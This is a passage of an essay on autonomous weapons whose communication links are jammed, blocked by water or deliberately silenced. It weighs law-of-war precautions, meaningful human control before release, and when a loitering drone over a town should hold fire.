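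O'Hanlon (2022) writes that radios can resist jamming by hopping between frequencies, and that better computers have made them better at it. He also expects much more dangerous disruption, including attacks on satellites, undersea cables and the software that runs the radios. Countermeasures therefore can't guarantee a link, but they give its users a chance of keeping it against an attacker, whereas no countermeasure can change the conductivity of salt water.

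Jamming can also leave part of a link working. C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare* (2018) describes CODE, a Pentagon research programme on drones that work together under jamming. Under its specifications, developers could count on at most 50,000 bits per second back to a commander. At that rate a 100-kilobyte picture takes 16 seconds, compared with 2.8 hours over the 50 km acoustic link described earlier. An operator with a 50,000-bit-per-second link could still look at a target before approving an attack, but the figure is a planning limit from 2018, and heavy jamming could leave no link.

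An army can foresee jamming too. The Atlantic Council advises American forces to assume that their communications will be "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited". A commander who launches a drone on that assumption cannot later call the loss of contact an emergency. Like a minelayer, the commander has to decide beforehand whether the weapon would be safe without human contact, and should not launch it to operate that way if it would be unsafe.

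### Restoring the link, holding fire or carrying on

The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the means available. Nobody can watch a mine's target by live video through kilometres of ocean, but designers can often program a drone to respond to jamming by changing frequency, climbing, leaving the jammed area or waiting. No treaty specifically requires attackers to restore a lost link, but the ordinary duty of precaution seems to require them to try wherever the attempt has few drawbacks.

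In *Navigating the Minefield*, a US Army War College paper, Bell (2025) recommends that a weapon generally hold fire when it loses all contact. Bell allows narrow exceptions if commanders have examined the particular contingency in advance, the area and time are strictly limited, and the weapon has a fail-safe, such as returning to base or deactivating itself. CAPTOR would have met the area limit, but its long stay in the water would be hard to reconcile with the time limit.

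*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, takes a similar position on policy. The group agrees that autonomy is valuable where communications fail, but it wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal attacks.

An enemy also chooses when to jam, so a weapon that gains freedom when it loses contact gives the enemy some influence over its behaviour. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that if software restores full permission to attack at the first good signal when the link returns, an enemy can switch that permission on and off with short bursts of jamming. He proposes that a weapon lose permission immediately and regain it slowly. To regain it, the weapon would need sustained good evidence, independent confirmation, a new order from an operator, or some combination of these.

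The obvious objection is that an enemy could then protect anything by jamming continuously. Oktenli replies that the weapon could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return, and that letting it attack on poor evidence would not defeat the jamming.

His reply does not remove the drawback of holding fire. A drone that only watches a rocket launcher does not stop it from firing, so the jamming does protect the launcher for a while. An army can look for the jammer, which reveals its position by transmitting, but that takes time. Whether the delay is worth accepting depends largely on who else might be hit. Holding fire is hard to justify when the target is a warship alone in open water, and much easier to justify when the target is near a market.

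### Choosing silence

A user who turns off a working link has less excuse than one whose link an enemy has jammed. Sparrow and Lucas call autonomy a requirement for an effective uncrewed submarine, because any transmission may reveal its presence. Contact is still possible, but it could make the submarine less effective. UNIDIR sees a paradox, because the silence that protects a weapon also prevents the updates and monitoring that would help its owner obey the law.

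Bell's account of the First World War shows how an argument from necessity can be used to justify setting aside rules that protect civilians. Naval rules required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. A submarine could do this only by surfacing, which left it easy to attack. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone and began sinking merchant ships without warning, citing military necessity among other reasons. That May a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,100 civilians.

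Obeying the rules was dangerous for the submarines but not impossible, and the same is true of an underwater weapon that could come up and ask for orders. Governments restated the old rules in a treaty of 1930, so the law did not accept the danger as an excuse. Navies largely behaved as though it had, and the United States fought the same kind of campaign against Japan. (Bell thinks the American campaign was more closely tied to military objectives, which is debatable, since it also sank merchant ships without warning.)

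A navy may still have good reasons for silence, but those reasons alone don't justify an attack, because a silent weapon can also hold fire. The same applies when water blocks the signal, since somebody decided to send the weapon that deep. In all three cases, the lack of a link explains why nobody can supervise the attack, but the user still has to show that an unsupervised attack is acceptable.

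### Whether control before release is enough

Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* that meaningful human control is not viable in some maritime uses. They argue that a person must be close enough to a system's individual decisions to be responsible for them. Someone who can intervene in each decision meets this standard, and in less sensitive uses someone who monitors the system may too. Someone who only decides when and how to use the system does not, but underwater links are often too slow or too short-ranged to allow more than that.

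Albrecht and colleagues argue that if a person must be responsible for each use of force, and only meaningful control can ensure this, then fully autonomous weapons are unjustifiable where such control is impossible. They would instead use software to advise people or to handle less sensitive tasks. A supporter of autonomous weapons might draw the opposite conclusion, that militaries may do without such control where it is impossible.

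In *Military autonomous underwater vehicles*, Tärnholm and Liwång (2022) present the main reply, that people exercise control through the whole series of decisions before a launch. A torpedo attack is irreversible after launch, so the crew weighs the consequences beforehand. On this view, control depends on what commanders know about the target and the weapon, how well their organisation has prepared them, and whether others can trace each decision afterwards.

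The reply works well for a torpedo fired at a frigate the captain has identified, because if it hits the frigate, nobody doubts who was responsible. It works less well for one of Tärnholm and Liwång's own examples, an armed underwater vehicle that spends three weeks without human contact. The vehicle leaves the fictional country of Southland to attack designated ships at a port in Northland. On the way it has to deal with islands, fishing grounds, a demilitarised zone, heavy civilian traffic and a neutral neighbour. Tärnholm and Liwång accept that the long gap between release and attack could make such a vehicle more controversial than a torpedo.

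Users therefore seem to have real control through the decisions they make before release, but only as far as they can predict what the weapon will meet. A captain can usually predict this for ten minutes and one ship, but nobody can for three weeks on a busy coast, and Albrecht and colleagues are right to worry about responsibility in that case.

Having a link does not guarantee control either. Albrecht and colleagues compare a poorly informed operator to someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. An officer who approves an attack after receiving only "submarine, bearing 040" is in nearly the same position.

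### A drone over a town

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it or its operator finds a target, then dives and explodes. Suppose a scout reports a lorry-mounted rocket launcher in an inhabited town, and an army sends a loitering munition to find it. The drone has a camera and can fly for 40 minutes. After ten minutes, an enemy jams the link between the drone and its operator.

Work gave three reasons why CAPTOR posed little risk: there were no civilian objects under water, the mine did not target surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. None of these applies here, because the town is full of civilians, the launcher looks like a lorry, and nobody has told the residents to leave.

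If there are 500 other lorries and vans in the town, and the drone's software has the same generous error rates assumed for the mine in the earlier example, 84% of its attacks would be on the wrong vehicle. A depth check could cut the mine's figure to 5%, but no single measurement separates a launcher from a lorry so well, especially if the crew has covered the launcher. Identifying the launcher correctly would still not show who was standing beside it.

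What the drone should do depends on how much a person had decided before the link failed:

| When the link fails | What the operator has decided | What the drone should do |
|---|---|---|
| In the last seconds of the dive | To hit this launcher now | Finish the attack |
| After the operator has picked out the launcher, but before the dive | Which target, but not when to strike | Follow it and hold fire |
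| During the search | Only the type of target | Hold fire and try to regain contact |
| With the battery nearly empty | Nothing further | Make the warhead safe and come down at a place chosen before launch |

The case in the first row resembles a torpedo whose wire breaks just before impact. The operator saw the street seconds earlier, and a sudden change of course might send the drone into a house. In the second row, the operator's information quickly becomes outdated. A person walks about 80 m in a minute, so an empty street can fill with people before the drone dives.

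Suppose the link returns for two seconds at 50,000 bits per second. That is ample time to send an order to attack, but only an eighth of a 100-kilobyte picture. The drone should therefore wait until the operator has received a complete, recent picture and replied to it. The same rule should apply if the operator had turned off the link to hide the drone, and the operator would have to accept the risk that transmitting again would reveal it.

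The hardest case is a launcher that is about to fire on another town, because holding fire may also lead to deaths. A commander could give permission in advance to attack any launcher that the drone sees firing. This adapts the idea of attacking only ships that are firing, and it would largely prevent the drone from mistaking delivery vans for launchers. But the commander would have to accept an unknown number of deaths among people nearby. That might be defensible if the district's residents have left, but it is very hard to defend if they are still at home.

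The undersea precedent is more useful if the army sends the same drone over open water, against a warship in an area that civilian ships have left after a public warning. The jamming could be as severe as in the town, but the drone would have far fewer ways to kill the wrong people. Bell also distinguishes the risk at open sea from the risk in a crowded city, though his conditions on time, area and fail-safes would still apply.
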